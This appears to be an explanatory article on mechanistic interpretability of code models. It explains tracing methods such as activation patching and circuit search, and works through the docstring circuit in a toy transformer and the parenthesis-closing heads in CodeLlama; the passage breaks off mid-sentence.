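# How Language Models Generate Code: Circuits Found by Mechanistic Interpretability

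## How a transformer writes code and how its computation is traced

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's output by the computation inside the network. Researchers often describe this as reverse engineering, like working back from a compiled binary, the form in which a machine runs a program, to source code that a person can read. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe the field's goal this way in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, with a trained model in place of the binary. Much of the work so far concerns English text, such as how a model recalls which city a landmark is in. A smaller group of studies concerns code, such as how a model closes a bracket, matches a quotation mark, recalls the type of a variable or picks a keyword.

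Miller, Rai and Yao (2025) reported in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* that programmers and researchers had widely adopted code-writing models in their daily work. The models whose internals researchers have analyzed are far smaller than the commercial models of 2026. CodeLlama-7B, which Miller, Rai and Yao studied, has 32 layers and about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Several of the best-known results come from GPT-2 small or from toy models with two to four layers.

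### From a line of Python to a score for each token

A language model reads and writes tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a run of punctuation, and a separate program called the tokenizer decides where to split the text. CodeLlama's tokenizer splits the line `print(str(1))` into six tokens: `print`, `(`, `str`, `(`, `1` and `))`. The two closing parentheses form one token. If three calls were open, the correct token would be `)))`, which is a separate vocabulary entry with its own score.

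Writing several closing parentheses as one token is harder than writing them one at a time. If the model wrote them one at a time, it would only need to decide at each step whether any call was still open. To write them as one token, it has to work out the whole count in advance, using the number of calls opened and the number already closed to choose between `))` and `)))` in a single prediction.

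A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, makes that prediction in the following way. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the prompt, the token's embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every layer then reads from the stream and adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the stream a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and whatever one layer writes stays there for later layers unless some component writes the negative and cancels it. Each layer has two parts, an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, so at the end

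final stream = embedding + all attention outputs + all feed-forward outputs

The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that researchers usually treat as a single multiplier on the whole sum. Finally, the model computes the dot product of the stream at the last position with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each result is that token's logit, its score as the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum of contributions from every component, and several of the tracing methods below depend on this.

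Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vectors from that position and all earlier ones. A softmax turns these dot products into weights that add up to one. The head then uses the weights to average the value vectors from the same positions, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed that the queries and keys determine where a head reads from, and that the values and the output matrix separately determine what it copies. The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. A label such as L30H0 means head 0 in layer 30.

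The feed-forward layer, or MLP, transforms each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The numbers in between are the neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes attention as mainly routing and combining information, and MLPs as often transforming it or retrieving facts.

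A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. The standard example uses two attention heads to continue a repeated sequence, so that after A B … A the model predicts B. Suppose a text mentions "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr D", and the tokenizer splits the surname into "D", "urs" and "ley". In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "urs" also records that "D" came just before. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "D" attends to that position because its predecessor was "D", and raises the logit of "urs".

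Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in toy transformers without MLPs, but only in those with at least two attention layers, because the mechanism uses two heads and the second needs the output of the first. Barez and colleagues describe later evidence that supports this account. Ablating the heads harms such a model's use of earlier context, and the heads appear abruptly in training, just as that ability sharply improves. The mechanism is more complex in larger models with MLPs. Programs repeat names constantly, so induction heads are an obvious candidate for the mechanism involved whenever a model writes an identifier it has already read.

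### A pair of prompts and a number to track

Tracing usually starts with two prompts that differ in one detail. For example, the unfinished Python lines `values = [1, 2` and `values = (1, 2` differ only in the opening bracket, so the first must be closed with `]` and the second with `)`. Researchers call the first the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt, although there is nothing wrong with the second as code.

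Code is better suited than prose to comparing paired prompts. A programming language has exact rules that determine which bracket is correct, and a short script can produce hundreds of pairs by swapping a bracket, a name or a type. Some ambiguity remains because a list can always continue. After `2`, for example, the model could reasonably write a comma or another digit. Miller and colleagues addressed this by preceding each line with a comment describing what it should print. Such tests have clear answers because each concerns a single token, but writing a working function takes many. According to Barez and colleagues, most circuit-discovery methods identify the computation behind one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to trace.

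The choice of prompt pair also determines what an experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of a model that process the landmark, while comparing it with the same words in Italian locates the parts that store the language. In the bracket example, a component that registers only that *some* bracket is open does the same thing on both prompts, so the comparison will miss it however important it is.

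With this pair, researchers usually track the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here `]` minus `)`. It stays the same when a component raises every closing bracket's logit equally, or when the chance that the list continues changes, as long as that affects both brackets equally. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this measure over the alternatives, as does *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). Probability distorts the size of an effect, because adding 2 to a logit may raise the token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting value. Accuracy is cruder still, because it changes only when one token overtakes another.

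The logit difference can also mislead. On a corrupted prompt, the model gives the wrong token a high logit. An intervention that only damages the model will flatten all its logits, which lowers the wrong token's logit and looks like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise also checking the logits of the correct and wrong tokens separately.

### Reading scores off the residual stream

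Direct logit attribution takes the least compute of the tracing methods and requires no intervention. It computes the dot product of one component's output with the vectors that the model uses to score tokens. Subtracting the result for `)` from the result for `]` gives that component's direct contribution to the logit difference. If the full difference is 3 and one head's output accounts for 1.5, the head supplied half of it. Researchers usually call this projection the logit lens when they apply it to the whole residual stream after each layer. It shows which token would score highest if the computation stopped there, so a researcher can see at about which layer the correct token enters the top ten and at which it reaches first place.

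The projection assumes that an early layer stores information in the format that the output step expects, which may be false. Rai and colleagues cite the language model BLOOM, where the top token in more than half of the earlier layers is often just the input token. A variant called the tuned lens corrects for the mismatch by training a small translation for each layer. Both lenses are correlational because they show what someone can decode from an activation, which may differ from what later layers use. Direct attribution also gives no credit to a head that works only by feeding another head, so the previous-token head in the induction circuit could score close to zero even though the circuit fails without it.

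### Patching and ablation

Activation patching tests cause and effect. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt and notes its logit difference. In a third run, again on the corrupted prompt, the researcher overwrites one activation, say the output of one head at the last position, with the value saved from the clean run, and lets the rest of the computation proceed as normal. If the logit difference moves towards its clean value, that activation carries some of the information that separates the two prompts. The usual score is

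recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after the patch. Then recovery = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 50%, so the patch closed half of the gap. Barez and colleagues point out that the score can exceed 100% if the patched run overshoots the clean one, or fall below 0% if it drops below the corrupted one. They also note that the score becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted values are close together, because the denominator is then near zero.

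Denoising copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, which tests whether the clean activations are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments are not symmetric. If a component C needs the right signal from both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two signals, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising just one does not break it.

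The second case occurs in real models. GPT-2 small completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification. Certain heads copy the name to the output, and when researchers knock one of them out, a backup head that normally does little takes over the copying. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, so the experiment showed only about 30% of the knocked-out head's real effect. A small effect in a noising experiment is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant.

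Denoising can miss the earlier parts of a circuit. A component late in the model has already received clean input from everything before it, so patching that component alone can restore the whole behaviour. Path patching helps by replacing the signal along only one connection, for example from head A to head B, and leaving A's other connections unchanged. It can therefore distinguish a head that acts through another head from one that acts directly on the output.

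Ablation removes a component's contribution without using a matched prompt. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over many prompts. Ablation is less specific than patching. A head may carry information about the language, the indentation and the open bracket, and ablating it removes all three, so a drop in performance does not reveal which one mattered. The substituted value can also be one that never occurs in normal use, in which case some of the damage comes from the unfamiliar value. Zero can cause this problem because it has no special meaning inside a network. The average is safer, but it can also be abnormal. If a component's activations lie on a circle, for example, their average is at the centre, where there are no activations. Some heads consistently make the correct answer less likely, so ablating them improves the score, and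 a circuit that omits them can appear to work better than the full model.

### Automated search, learned features and steering

Testing components one at a time by hand is slow, and the number of connections grows much faster than the number of components. ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates this by working backwards from the model's output, patching each connection in turn and deleting it if the chosen metric changes by less than a threshold. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit. ACDC needs a separate run for every connection it tests, so it requires a lot of computation on large models, and its result depends on the threshold and the order of the tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from two forward runs and one backward run, by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient of the metric. The estimate is linear and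 may miss effects that arise only when several connections change together. A third approach uses gradient descent to learn which connections to remove. According to Barez and colleagues, it usually finds sparser circuits, but the optimisation introduces some randomness.

All these searches return a list of components and connections, but they don't show what each one does. Heads and whole MLPs are coarse units for working that out, and single neurons are often no better, because many respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers can instead study features, which they extract with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to represent a model's activations as a few active features out of a large learned set. A person or another model then labels a feature by inspecting the texts that activate it most strongly. By mid-2024 researchers were extracting features this way from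 models with billions of parameters.

An SAE only approximates the activations it rewrites. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring how much of the model's performance survives when the reconstruction replaces the original, and whether training with another random seed yields the same features. A label remains a guess until someone changes the feature and the output changes to match. (A more radical remedy for tangled components is to train the model itself with nearly all its weights at zero, which gives a weight-sparse transformer; an ordinary model is called dense.)

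Steering means deliberately changing a model's activations while it runs. The researcher adds a direction to the activations, or scales one up or down. The direction can be an SAE feature or the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts. Successful steering shows that the direction can change the output, but not whether the model normally relies on it. For example, researchers have found a single direction that moves a chat model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that refusal may also depend on other structures that nobody has identified. Steering may also disturb behaviour the researcher didn't intend to change, and an intervention that works on one model may fail on another.

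### Testing a proposed circuit

After finding a circuit, researchers measure its faithfulness, which is how closely its computation matches the full model's. To test sufficiency, they keep the circuit intact, replace all activations outside it with corrupted or average ones, and measure how much of the model's performance remains. To test necessity, they ablate the circuit and measure how much performance is lost. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

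Such percentages mean little without a baseline, because keeping any large enough piece of a network may preserve some of the behaviour, and removing any large enough piece may destroy it. Researchers therefore compare a circuit with random sets of components or connections of the same size. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test. They built 100 random circuits by taking random walks through the model from input to output, and tested whether the proposed circuit did better than at least 90% of them. They applied the test to four published circuits from small transformers. Two were from GPT-2 small, one for indirect object identification and one for choosing a later year in phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19". The others were an induction circuit and a circuit for completing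 Python docstrings.

The proposed circuits were clearly better than chance. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But none of the four matched the full model on a strict test of equivalence, and some included unnecessary connections. Deleting about half the connections in the year circuit, or about a fifth of those in the name circuit, had little effect on faithfulness.

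Tests of whether the circuits were necessary gave less consistent results. Knocking out the induction circuit or either GPT-2 circuit did significantly more harm than knocking out a random circuit of equal size drawn from the whole model, but knocking out the docstring circuit did not. On the two GPT-2 tasks, knocking out the entire model did less harm than knocking out the proposed circuit when the replacement activations came from a corrupted prompt. This odd result disappeared when the activations were replaced with zeros instead. Shi and colleagues concluded that the effect of a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

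Circuits found in newer work on larger models pass the random test easily. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) covers GPT-2 and three models of three to four billion parameters. At the size where the discovered circuits first reached 85% faithfulness, they scored 85.6 to 93.5 percentage points higher than random sets of connections. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of the 75 circuits ranked above all 100 random sets of the same size. With margins this wide, passing the test has become a minimum requirement that does little to distinguish a good circuit from a mediocre one.

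Comparing a circuit with others that also score well is harder. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) uses the term circuit non-uniqueness for cases where two different circuits both reproduce a model's performance on a task, and measures their similarity by the share of connections they have in common. If two faithful circuits share few connections, neither is clearly *the* mechanism. How often this happens probably varies with the task. In the animacy study, after 32 connections were removed from GPT-2, a repeat search found no circuit with a faithfulness above 0.024, which suggests that the model had no substitute circuit for that task.

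Selecting circuits by faithfulness alone can also discard a better circuit that the search has already found. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automated searches with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of equal size from the same method on prompts that the search had not used. In some comparisons, the circuit with the better faithfulness score behaved worse on the new prompts.

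## Repeating argument names in a Python docstring

The docstring circuit that Shi and colleagues tested comes from a 2023 study by Heimersheim and Janiak, an early worked example of a circuit for code in a model small enough to study one attention head at a time. A docstring documents a Python function in text below the function's first line, and one common format gives each argument its own line. The prompt below is modelled on an example in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). The next token should be `shape`.

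```
def f(self, files, mode, state, size, shape, option):
    """short garden notes
    :param state: river market
    :param size: paper window
    :param
```

The model is a toy transformer with four attention layers, 32 heads and no MLPs, trained on English text and Python. Some secondary accounts misidentify it as GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers and includes MLPs. Heimersheim and Janiak found the task by searching code for places where this model did much better than a similar one with three layers.

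In an ordinary docstring, the documented arguments come first in the definition, so at least three rules give the right name. The model could find the last documented argument in the definition and take the next one. It could count docstring lines and take the argument with the same number. Or it could exclude the names already documented and take the earliest one left. Heimersheim and Janiak were fairly certain that the model used at least the first two rules to some degree. They added extra arguments to the definition to isolate the first. In the prompt above, only the first rule gives `shape`, the argument after `size`. Counting lines would give `state`, and exclusion would give `files`.

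The extra arguments made the task harder. The model predicted the right name in about 75% of the original prompts and 56% of the new ones. Choosing randomly among the six names would be right 17% of the time.

### From `size` to `shape`

Heimersheim and Janiak measured the logit of the correct name minus the highest logit among the wrong argument names. This difference averaged about 0.5 for the full model. They patched in the noising direction, looking for patches that lowered the difference. They used three corruptions, each replacing different names with random words: `shape` in the definition, `state` and `size` in the definition, or `state` and `size` in the docstring. For each corruption, they first patched the residual stream at every layer and position to see where the information was, then patched each head's output to see which heads had moved it.

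The copying happens in the last layer, layer 3 (counting from 0). With `shape` corrupted, patching affected the output at the position of `shape` before layer 3 and at the final `param` after it. Heads L3H0 and L3H6, which the researchers called argument mover heads, were mainly responsible. From the final `param`, both attend to all the argument names in the definition, but about twice as strongly to `shape`. This mild preference is consistent with the small average logit difference.

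The preference for `shape` comes from information that earlier heads wrote at its position. Corrupting `state` and `size` in the definition showed that the model relies mostly on `size`. The relevant information is at `size` before layer 1, mostly at the following comma before layer 2, and at `shape` before layer 3. L1H4 moves it from `size` to the comma, and L2H0 moves it from the comma to `shape`. Both heads spread their attention over the last few tokens, so the researchers called them fuzzy previous-token heads. After layer 2, the residual stream at `shape` records that `size` came just before it.

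The final `param` also needs a copy of `size` to compare with that record. In the experiment with corrupted docstring names, this information moved in a single step, in layer 1, from `size` in the docstring to the final `param`. L1H4 moves it, this time acting as an induction head: from the final `param`, it attends to `size`, the token that followed the previous `param`. After a quick extra patching experiment, Heimersheim and Janiak proposed, with less confidence, that L1H4 relies on L0H2 as its previous-token head.

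The two strands meet at the argument movers in layer 3. According to *Docstring official*, a documentation page for the circuit-analysis library AutoCircuit, L1H4 feeds their queries, L2H0 feeds their keys, and the embedding of `shape` feeds their values. The query at the final `param` contains `size`, which matches the record of `size` in the key at `shape`, so the heads copy `shape` to the output.

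The longest chain has three heads in series, running from L1H4 through L2H0 to an argument mover, which Heimersheim and Janiak call three levels of composition. Three layers should therefore be enough for the task, but the three-layer attention-only model failed. They attribute the failure to coincidence, and three-layer models with MLPs succeeded.

### How the circuit finds the most recent line

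The prompt contains two earlier `param` tokens, one before `state` and one before `size`. L1H4 attends much more to `size`, the later name, whereas a simple induction head would attend equally to both. Swapping the two names' positional embeddings (vectors that encode each token's position) in L1H4's input had little effect on its attention, so these embeddings probably explain little of the preference.

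The information about order comes from L0H4, which gives roughly the same attention score to every token it can attend to. The causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions, so later positions have more tokens to attend to. Attention weights must add up to one, so each token's share is smaller at later positions, which makes the weights a signal of position. If all the scores were equal, each weight would be 1/20 at the twentieth token and 1/40 at the fortieth. In L0H4, the largest weight goes to the marker at the start of the text, and this weight falls as the distance from the marker grows.

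Heimersheim and Janiak tested this by swapping L0H4's attention patterns at `state` and `size` in the docstring. The swap reversed L1H4's preference, so it favoured the earlier line.

Two more heads help the circuit. L0H5 mostly rewrites the embedding of the current token into a form that later heads read. Patching it changed the logit difference by up to 1.1, but forcing it to attend only to the current token lowered the difference by less than 0.1. L1H2 slightly reduces the argument movers' attention to names in the docstring, which makes the model less likely to repeat `size`.

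### How much the circuit explains

To test the whole circuit, Heimersheim and Janiak kept eight heads and replaced the output of each remaining head with its value from a corrupted prompt. The eight were L0H2, L0H4, L0H5, L1H2, L1H4, L2H0, L3H0 and L3H6.

| Heads running normally | Correct name predicted |
|---|---|
| All 32 | 56% |
| All except L0H0 and L2H2 | 72% |
| The eight-head circuit | 42% |
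| The eight plus L1H0 | 48% |
| The eight plus L1H0, L0H1 and L2H3 | 58% |
| None (random choice of name) | 17% |

The full model does better on these prompts without L0H0 and L2H2. This makes the 58% harder to interpret, because the eleven-head circuit leaves out both heads and so could match the full model's accuracy while still lacking heads that help.

Heimersheim and Janiak said that their circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance, but the share depends on the measure. By accuracy, the eight heads recover 25 of the 39 percentage points between chance and the full model, or 64%. They do much worse by logit difference. The full model averages 0.48, but Conmy and colleagues measured an average of −0.62 for the eight heads, which means that the best wrong name scored higher than the right one on average. Heimersheim and Janiak had also suggested which connections between the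 heads mattered, but they had no software for testing individual connections. When Conmy and colleagues kept only those 37 connections, the average fell to −1.6.

Some of the missing performance probably comes from heads that respond only to the layout of the prompt. Patching misses these heads because the clean and corrupted prompts have the same layout. L0H2 and L0H4 are examples, and the researchers had to add them by hand. The model may also still be using another rule. Counting lines gives the wrong name on these prompts, but a head that narrows the choice to argument names would still help. L2H3 attends to all the names in the definition without favouring the right one, and adding it with L0H1 raised accuracy by ten points.

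Shi and colleagues' results also suggest that the circuit is incomplete. The circuit passed their minimality test, which looks for connections whose removal matters no more than removing one from a randomly added path, but it failed their independence test. When they knocked out the circuit, the performance of the rest of the model still varied with the full model's performance, so some of the relevant information remained outside the circuit.

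Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Heimersheim and Janiak had described it in terms of connections and token positions, but had tested it by keeping whole heads at every position. When Miller and colleagues kept the heads only at their stated positions, faithfulness fell sharply, which suggests that the heads also contribute significantly at other positions. In tests of individual connections, the circuit scored much better when they replaced everything outside it with average activations than when they used activations from a corrupted prompt. This may be partly because a corrupted prompt supplies other argument names, while an average supplies no particular name. The probability of the correct name also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit can score well on average and still fail on many of them.

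### The several functions of L1H4

L1H4 works as a previous-token head at the comma in the definition and as an induction head at the final `param`. Heimersheim and Janiak checked this with short sequences of the form S A B C S, where A, B and C are different words and S is a repeated token. At the second S, a pure induction head would attend to A and a pure previous-token head would attend to C.

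L1H4's behavior depended on S. When S was `param`, or a new line followed by six spaces, the head attended mostly to A. When S was a comma, it attended to the comma itself and the few tokens before it. For most ordinary words, such as "lemon", it attended only to the start marker, which researchers usually interpret as a head being inactive. The surrounding tokens also mattered, since replacing C with an equals sign made the head switch to induction even when S was a comma. The researchers thought this might help with default values, as in `size=None, files="/home"`.

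In a follow-up study, researchers examined the head's behaviour across the model's training data. They sampled 5,000 prompts of web text and code and collected about five million rows of attention, each holding the head's weights from one position. They assigned a row to a behaviour only if that behaviour accounted for at least 95% of the pattern. The most common behaviour was attention to the previous few tokens, followed by inactivity and by rows that fitted no category. At new lines followed by three or seven spaces, about 87% of rows fitted no category. In many of these, the head seemed to attend from one indented line to another with deeper indentation.

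A head's attention pattern alone does not show that the model uses that head. The researchers therefore built prompts for three of the behaviours and forced L1H4 to attend only to the start marker, one position at a time. The table shows the effect at the position where each behaviour occurs.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before → after | Mean probability of the correct token, before → after |
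|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attention to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attention to previous tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Doing the same at other positions had little effect, so on these prompts the model depends on L1H4 for all three functions. The researchers wrote the prompts to bring out each behaviour, so the drops do not show how much the head matters in typical code. They also did not explain how the head switches between functions. Naming a head after its role in one task is risky, because someone who studied only the final `param` would call L1H4 an induction head and miss its other functions.

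### Matching names or copying by position

Binding a variable means linking its name to another fact about it, such as its type (covered in a later section), so that the model can retrieve one from the other. The docstring circuit only links each argument to the name before it, and uses that link to predict `shape` after `size`.

The extra arguments rule out copying by absolute position, because `shape` is the fifth argument after `self` but belongs on the third docstring line. The link still depends on relative position. L1H4 and L2H0 each attend about one token back, and together they reach from `shape` to `size` because only a comma separates the two names.

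Adding type annotations would test this dependence. In `size: int, shape: str`, the tokens just before `shape` are a comma and `int`. If the heads look back a fixed distance, the record at `shape` will contain `int`, and the match with `size` will fail. If the model still predicts `shape`, some component must be separating argument names from the text between them.

A second experiment would test whether the record alone determines the model's prediction. It would swap L2H0's outputs at `shape` and `option`, which moves the record of `size` to `option`. If the model then predicts `option`, the argument movers are following the record regardless of its position. If the model still predicts `shape`, the argument movers must also be using the order of the names or some other cue.

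The docstring could also list the arguments in a different order from the definition. If `size` comes first and `state` second, the circuit should predict `size` again, since `size` follows `state` in the definition. A model that tracked which arguments were still undocumented would predict a different name. Heimersheim and Janiak reported none of these three experiments. Their patching shows that the model compares names, but not how much the comparison depends on the exact layout of the definition.

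### A test for automated circuit search

The docstring circuit soon became a standard test for automated search, because researchers could compare their results with a circuit found by hand. Conmy and colleagues, including Heimersheim, ran their search method, ACDC, on the model's 1,377 connections. One run kept 34 connections, close to the 37 in the hand-made circuit. It recovered L0H5, L1H4, L2H0 and both argument movers. It also found L1H0, which Heimersheim and Janiak had added only to improve accuracy, and showed for the first time how that head connects to the others. It missed L1H2, which appeared only in larger circuits, and also L0H2 and L0H4, as expected when all the prompts share one layout.

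Conmy and colleagues compared methods using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a method separates the connections in the hand-made circuit from the rest. Perfect separation scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. ACDC scored 0.982 on the docstring task, 0.869 on indirect object identification and 0.853 on the year task. On the docstring task, a method that learns by gradient descent which components to keep scored 0.937, and one that ranks components by their gradients scored 0.805. These runs replaced removed connections with activations from corrupted prompts. When zeros were used instead, ACDC's docstring score fell to 0.906 and the gradient-descent method's fell to 0.428, which is worse than guessing.

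ACDC's search treated each head as one unit across the whole prompt, so its output could not separate the two roles of L1H4. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that can distinguish what a head does at different positions. The method splits a component's activation into a part of interest, usually its deviation from the average, and a remainder, then calculates how much of each part reaches later components. The search takes seconds, while ACDC often takes hours. Its average AUC for recovering the heads in the hand-made circuits was 0.97 across the same three tasks. On each task, it found a circuit that fully matched the model's performance with fewer components than ACDC or edge attribution patching needed.

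These AUC scores measure agreement with a hand-made circuit that is incomplete. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that such circuits probably include unnecessary connections and omit important ones. Another of their ACDC runs found a circuit with 98 connections and an average logit difference of 0.32, which is far closer to the full model's 0.48 than the hand-made circuit's −1.6 is. A method that returned this better circuit would be penalized for every connection that the hand-made one lacks. Scoring by position adds uncertainty, because the original study left some positions unstated. *Docstring official* filled them in based on its author's reading of the study, and Heimersheim briefly checked the result and considered it reasonable.

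## Closing parentheses in CodeLlama and six other models

CodeLlama-7B has 1,024 attention heads, compared with 32 in the docstring model, and Miller and colleagues did not try to find the complete circuit it uses to close parentheses. They used the logit lens and direct logit attribution to find the parts of the model that raise the score of the right token, then looked at where the most influential attention heads attend. They did no patching or ablation, so their findings describe what each part adds to the final scores but not what would happen without it.

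### Two, three and four parentheses

The study used 168 prompts, each consisting of a comment and an unfinished `print` line. The lines nest calls to `str`, `list` or `set`. They contain two to twelve opening parentheses, and many already close some of the calls. For example, `print(str(str(str(str(1))` opens five parentheses and closes two, so the next token should be `)))`.

| Parentheses in the correct token | Prompts | Wrong token for comparison | Accuracy |
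|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 56 | `)` | 100% |
| Three | 84 | `))` | 76.2% |
| Four | 28 | `)))` | 100% |

The low figure for three parentheses probably reflects deep nesting and has little to do with the token `)))` itself. All 20 failures came from prompts with nine to eleven opening parentheses, and no prompt in the four-parenthesis group had more than eight. The researchers could not balance the groups, because the tokenizer decides how a long run of closing parentheses splits into tokens. Miller and colleagues suggest that as the numbers grow, the model has more trouble tracking how many parentheses the line has opened and closed, and working out the difference.

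The correct token becomes the top prediction late in the model. With the 32 layers numbered from 0, `))` typically enters the top ten at layer 18 and ranks first from layer 25 onward. The longer tokens rank first only in the final layers. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that two parentheses are easier. The model may instead favor `))` by default, which would also make the correct token rank first earlier on prompts where two is correct.

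The researchers also measured how much each layer pushes the model towards the correct token over the wrong one. The largest contributions came from layers 27 and 30 for two parentheses, 30 and 31 for three, and 31 and 26 for four. Overall, attention layers contributed as much as feed-forward layers or more. For two and three parentheses, the largest contributions towards the wrong token came from feed-forward layers.

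### L30H0 and L27H24

A few heads account for most of attention's contribution. On prompts that need `))`, the two strongest are L30H0 and L27H24. Both attend mainly to the name of the innermost call still open. In the example above, this is the second `str`, because the third and fourth are already closed. Neither head could pick out that name without some information about which calls are closed.

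L30H0 promotes the token with the number of parentheses still needed, while L27H24 promotes `))` regardless of the number. L27H24 therefore helps when the right answer is two and hurts performance when it is three or four. Miller and colleagues call this "incorrect knowledge association", since the head attends to the right place but promotes the wrong token. L27H24 also favours `)))` over `))))`, as shown by its negative score on prompts that need four parentheses, where the comparison token is `)))`.

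L30H0 could find the answer by attending to the innermost open call, because the number of closing parentheses needed equals that call's depth. In the example, `print` is at depth one, the first `str` at depth two and the second at depth three. If earlier layers stored each call's depth at its position, L30H0 would only need to copy the number. The attention patterns are consistent with this explanation, but Miller and colleagues did not test it.

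### Scoring the components of seven models

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, ran a larger study to find out why models make this kind of error. They examined four sizes of GPT-2, starting at 124 million parameters, and three models of about seven billion: Pythia-6.9B, CodeLlama-7B and Llama 2 7B, the general-purpose model that CodeLlama is based on. Each model's tokenizer has single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, and the researchers wrote a prompt template for each. The following prompt needs `)))`:

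```
#print the string 454
print(str(str(454
```

The other templates contain zero, one or three `str` calls. For each template, the researchers generated 350 training, 150 development and 150 test prompts that differed only in the three-digit number.

These prompts test counting less well than Miller and colleagues' did. No call is closed yet, so the answer is the number of calls, which can also be inferred from the prompt's length. A component could therefore score perfectly by tracking its position in the text. The evidence for L30H0 is stronger than for the other components because it also promoted the right token on the more varied prompts.

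Rai and colleagues scored each attention head and neuron by projecting its output at the last position onto the vocabulary. They used two tests:

- **Correctness:** The component is correct on a prompt if it gives the right token a logit at least as high as those of the other three parenthesis tokens.
- **Promotion:** The component promotes a token if the token's logit is at least half the highest logit that the component gives to anything in the vocabulary.

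Suppose a prompt needs `)))`, and a head gives logits of 2.0 to `)))`, 1.5 to `))`, 1.2 to `))))` and 0.3 to `)`. The head is correct because `)))` has the highest logit of the four. Across all tokens, the head's highest logit is 2.4. The threshold for promotion is 1.2, so the head also promotes two wrong tokens, `))` and `))))`.

A head that always promotes `))` would score 100% on the two-parenthesis prompts and 0% on the rest, so a high score on one template is weak evidence that a component counts parentheses. Rai and colleagues therefore called a component's mechanism sound only if it was correct on at least 70% of the prompts in each of two or more templates, and faulty otherwise. All seven models scored 99% or 100% on prompts with one or two closing parentheses, so the table shows accuracy only for three and four.

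| Model | Accuracy, three | Accuracy, four | Heads reaching 70% on one template | On two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 11 of 144 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 10 of 384 | 2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 18 of 720 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 38 of 1,200 | 4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% | 18 of 1,024 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 98% | 87% | 27 of 1,024 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 100% | 83% | 23 of 1,024 | 4 |

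L30H0 in CodeLlama was the only component in any model to reach 70% on all four templates. It was correct almost 100% of the time, while the full model averaged 96%. This comparison favours the head, which only has to rank the right token above three others, whereas the model has to rank it above every other token in the vocabulary. In Llama 2, L30H0 reached 70% for two and three parentheses, so it probably already had part of this function before CodeLlama's extra training on code.

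Neurons were even more specialized. Depending on the model, between 155 and 1,893 neurons reached 70% on one template, but at most six in any model reached it on two, and none reached it on three.

Rai and colleagues used the promotion test to measure how selective each component was. They calculated recall (the share of prompts needing a token on which the component promotes it) and precision (the share of promotions that are right). Most components scored low on both. A few had high recall, but none had high precision, so even the better ones tended to raise wrong tokens along with the right one. The researchers call this noisy promotion. The output vectors of the four tokens may cause some of the noise, because if they are similar, almost anything that raises one will raise the others.

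### A neuron that works in both directions

L19N11, neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama, shows why neurons generalize so poorly. A neuron's output is a fixed vector *v* multiplied by a coefficient *m*, which depends on the input. Its direct contribution to the logit of token *t* is

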